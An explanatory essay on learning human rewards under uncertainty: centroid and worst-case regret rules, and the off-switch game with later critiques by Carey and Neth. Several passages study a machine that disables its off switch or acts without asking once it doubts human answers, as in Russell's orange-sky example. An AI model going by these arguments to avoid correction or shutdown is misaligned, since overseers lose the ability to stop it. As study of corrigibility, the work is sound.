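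The soft-optimal centroid is the pseudo-reward from earlier, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy that is optimal under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward, as long as the environment stays the same and the behaviour model is right. This guarantee doesn't require the true reward to lie within the bounds.

In a new environment, the centroid minimises only the average regret over the rewards in the set. That average doesn't cover a person whose reward lies outside the set, and the regret can be large even for a person whose reward lies inside it. If the commuter's onward trains start running late 20% of the time, a machine using the soft-optimal centroid would keep choosing the interchange route, now worth 7.2, over the direct train, worth 8.

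The same paper shows this in a simulation on a grid of 100 squares. In the new environment, the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. The machine tried to repeat the person's actions in the same squares. This makes sense if the person liked pressing the arrows, but not if they were trying to get somewhere.

With limited data, the method again bounds the reward. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method replaces very low estimated probabilities with a floor that the designer chooses. A floor of 1% means that no action has a reward below −4.6, and a floor of 0.01% lowers this limit to −9.2. An action the person never takes gets exactly the limit, so the designer's choice of floor determines its estimated reward. The accuracy guarantee requires a floor no higher than the true probability of the rarest action, and the data it needs grow in inverse proportion to the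 floor. Lowering the limit from −4.6 to −9.2 therefore takes a hundred times as much data.

For the drawer, the centroid assigns 1 to leaving it alone and 0 to clearing it, whatever K is. A machine using the centroid would leave the drawer alone even if the learner had information that the papers were rubbish and that only the effort had stopped the person from clearing it. Lazzati and Metelli intend the method for designers who lack such information.

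### Protecting against the worst compatible reward

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability*, Lazzati and Metelli propose a more cautious rule, which ignores the candidates' probabilities and minimises the largest regret under any of them. If the machine clears the drawer with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the papers are rubbish and qK when one of them matters. The larger of these regrets is smallest when they are equal, so q = 1/(1 + K).

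| K | Averaging | Largest regret | Worst-case rule: probability of clearing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | clear | 25 | 3.8% | 0.96 |
| 50 | clear | 50 | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 100 | leave | 1 | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| 200 | leave | 1 | 0.5% | 0.995 |

Under the worst-case rule, a machine that can't randomise would clear the drawer only if K were below 1. The rule gives the important paper the same weight whether its probability is 1% or 99%. With K = 50, the rule limits everyone's regret to 0.98, but the average regret is also 0.98, compared with 0.5 under averaging.

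Doubling the bound roughly halves the machine's willingness to act. In other problems, doubling it leaves the choice unchanged and only weakens the guarantee. For example, if behaviour doesn't show which of two options is better, the machine still tosses a coin, which limits its expected regret to R. Doubling the bound doubles this limit, and without a bound every choice has infinite worst-case regret.

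The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the compatible set. If the learner assumes K is 50 but it is really 500, the machine still clears the drawer 2% of the time. When the paper matters, the machine's expected regret is 9.8, ten times the guaranteed limit.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the worst-case rule on a simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. The machine had to estimate how much a person preferred always steering right to always steering left, and the true value was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, left a set of compatible rewards that gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The rule picked the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

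The range includes both signs, so the feedback hadn't established which way of steering the person preferred. The designer can tell this from the size of the guaranteed error, and so knows to collect more feedback. But that figure depends on the assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the feedback had consisted only of rankings, allowing rewards up to 2 would have doubled the midpoint to 0.40, which happens to be nearly right, but it would also have doubled the largest error to 1.64.

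The safest choice is easy to misjudge. In one of the paper's examples, three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one candidate reward, and 1 − δ, 1 and 0 under another, where δ is small. Always taking the first action loses at most δ. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two equally would be better, but that loses 0.5 under the first candidate. With δ = 0.1, the best mixture takes the second action only 9% of the time and loses at most 0.09.

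The rule is also hard to compute. The paper's algorithm covers problems like the road, where the answer is the difference in value between two given policies. When the machine has to choose a policy for a new environment, finding the worst reward is generally intractable. In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli themselves call the worst-case approach potentially too conservative and say it is unclear what bias the shape of the bounded set introduces.

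### Asking before acting

All three rules assume that the machine has to decide alone, but it could also ask a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that is considering an action worth u to a person. Only the person knows u. The machine can act at once, which brings u, switch itself off, which brings 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the machine off.

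A rational person approves the action exactly when u is at least zero, so deferring yields the larger of u and 0. Its expected value is at least as high as that of acting at once or switching off. Deferring avoids the loss from acting when u is negative and keeps the gain that switching off would give up when u is positive, so it is strictly better than either if the machine gives some probability to both cases. If the prior's support excludes every negative u, the machine gains nothing by deferring.

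This is the off-switch theorem. The incentive to defer comes from the machine's uncertainty about the reward and the information in the person's response. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a machine that can't learn anything more about the reward behaves as if the average reward were certain. If it can learn more from another source, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself. The theorem covers a single decision in which the person's response is the only new information and there is no penalty for asking.

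The guarantee also assumes that the machine starts with the correct prior. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that if the prior or the assumed form of the reward function is wrong, the posterior need not approach the truth, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Misleading answers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how little error it takes to remove the incentive. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for a client. It believes the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks, she approves 90% of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage is only 0.5, so asking would be worse than booking at once if the interruption inconvenienced her by more than that.

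Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether she wants the hotel or not. She might be mistaken or lying, or the assistant might mishear her. Asking is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

The same calculation works for any uniform prior from −L to U, where L is the worst loss and U the greatest gain. Assume that U is larger than L, so that the assistant would book if it couldn't ask. The chance of a positive value is U/(U + L), and the average positive value is U/2, so these cases contribute U²/(2(U + L)) to the expected value of booking. The negative cases subtract L²/(2(U + L)). Deferring keeps a share 1 − ε of the gains and a share ε of the losses, so it is better than booking at once if

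(1 − ε)U² − εL² > U² − L².

This simplifies to

ε < L² / (U² + L²).

With U = 90, the assumed worst loss has a large effect:

| Worst loss in the prior | Advantage of asking if answers are reliable | Highest rate of misleading answers at which the assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.012% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.31% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 4.7% |
| 40 | 6.2 | 16% |

Understating the worst loss by a factor of ten makes the assistant about a hundred times less tolerant of mistakes. If the prior puts the worst loss at 1 and the client's answers are misleading 1% of the time, the assistant expects the booking to be worth about 21 even when she refuses it, so it has no reason to ask.

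Neth explains that this doesn't contradict the general theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average, because a machine that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. With a worst loss of 10 and ε = 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing the client's answer and then deciding freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because the assistant would book regardless of her answer.

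The theorem about free information applies only to an agent that maximises expected reward and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Neth argues that real machines may meet neither condition. A designer might want a machine to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and some decision rules that do this can lead it to refuse information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and even a small chance of updating wrongly can make it rational to refuse information in some situations.

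The hidden cost K affects deference in the same way as the worst loss L. Suppose the machine can ask before clearing the drawer, and the owner's answers are misleading 5% of the time. If K is below about 5, the machine clears the drawer without asking, because a mistaken refusal would do more harm on average than a lost paper. If K is between 5 and about 1,900, it asks. If K is above that range, it leaves the drawer alone without asking, because a mistaken approval would be too dangerous. The owner's past behaviour is the same in all three cases, so whether the machine asks the owner depends on the assumed size of K.

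Mistakes do less harm to the incentive if people make them mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a person who approves the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βu)), and a machine whose belief about u is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is then

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine).

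The slope measures how strongly the person's answer depends on u. With β = 1 and μ = 1, deferring is worse than acting by 0.13 if σ is 1, but better by 0.60 if σ is 3. The person is equally error-prone in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the width of the machine's belief. A machine that is certain of u never gains by deferring, and it loses whenever the person might answer wrongly.

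### Whether a machine should always obey

One reply is that a machine shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues also found that robots with correct models did better than blindly obedient ones. In the hotel example, if the true range is −10 to 90 and 5% of the client's answers are misleading, a machine that defers would serve her less well, because deferring is worth 38.45 on average and booking at once is worth 40.

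Neth accepts that ignoring the client can be rational from the machine's point of view, and that this looks acceptable if the machine's prior is reasonable, but it can look very bad if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was meant to protect people from the difficulty of writing down the right reward function, but a correct prior over rewards is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about our answers, it goes ahead without asking.

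The reply is right about a machine with a correct prior, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether the prior is correct. The client's earlier bookings may give little evidence of how bad an unfamiliar hotel could be. A designer might respond by making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the machine less useful, especially when it had many possible actions.

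Neither overestimating nor underestimating the worst loss is always safer. Suppose the designer must choose between worst losses of 10 and 40 for the hotel prior, and 5% of answers are misleading. If the designer assumes 10 when the truth is 40, the assistant books without asking, and the client loses an average of 4.3. If the designer assumes 40 when the truth is 10, the assistant asks when it shouldn't, and the client loses an average of 1.6. If 15% of answers are misleading, the client loses an average of 0.6 from the first error and 5.7 from the second.
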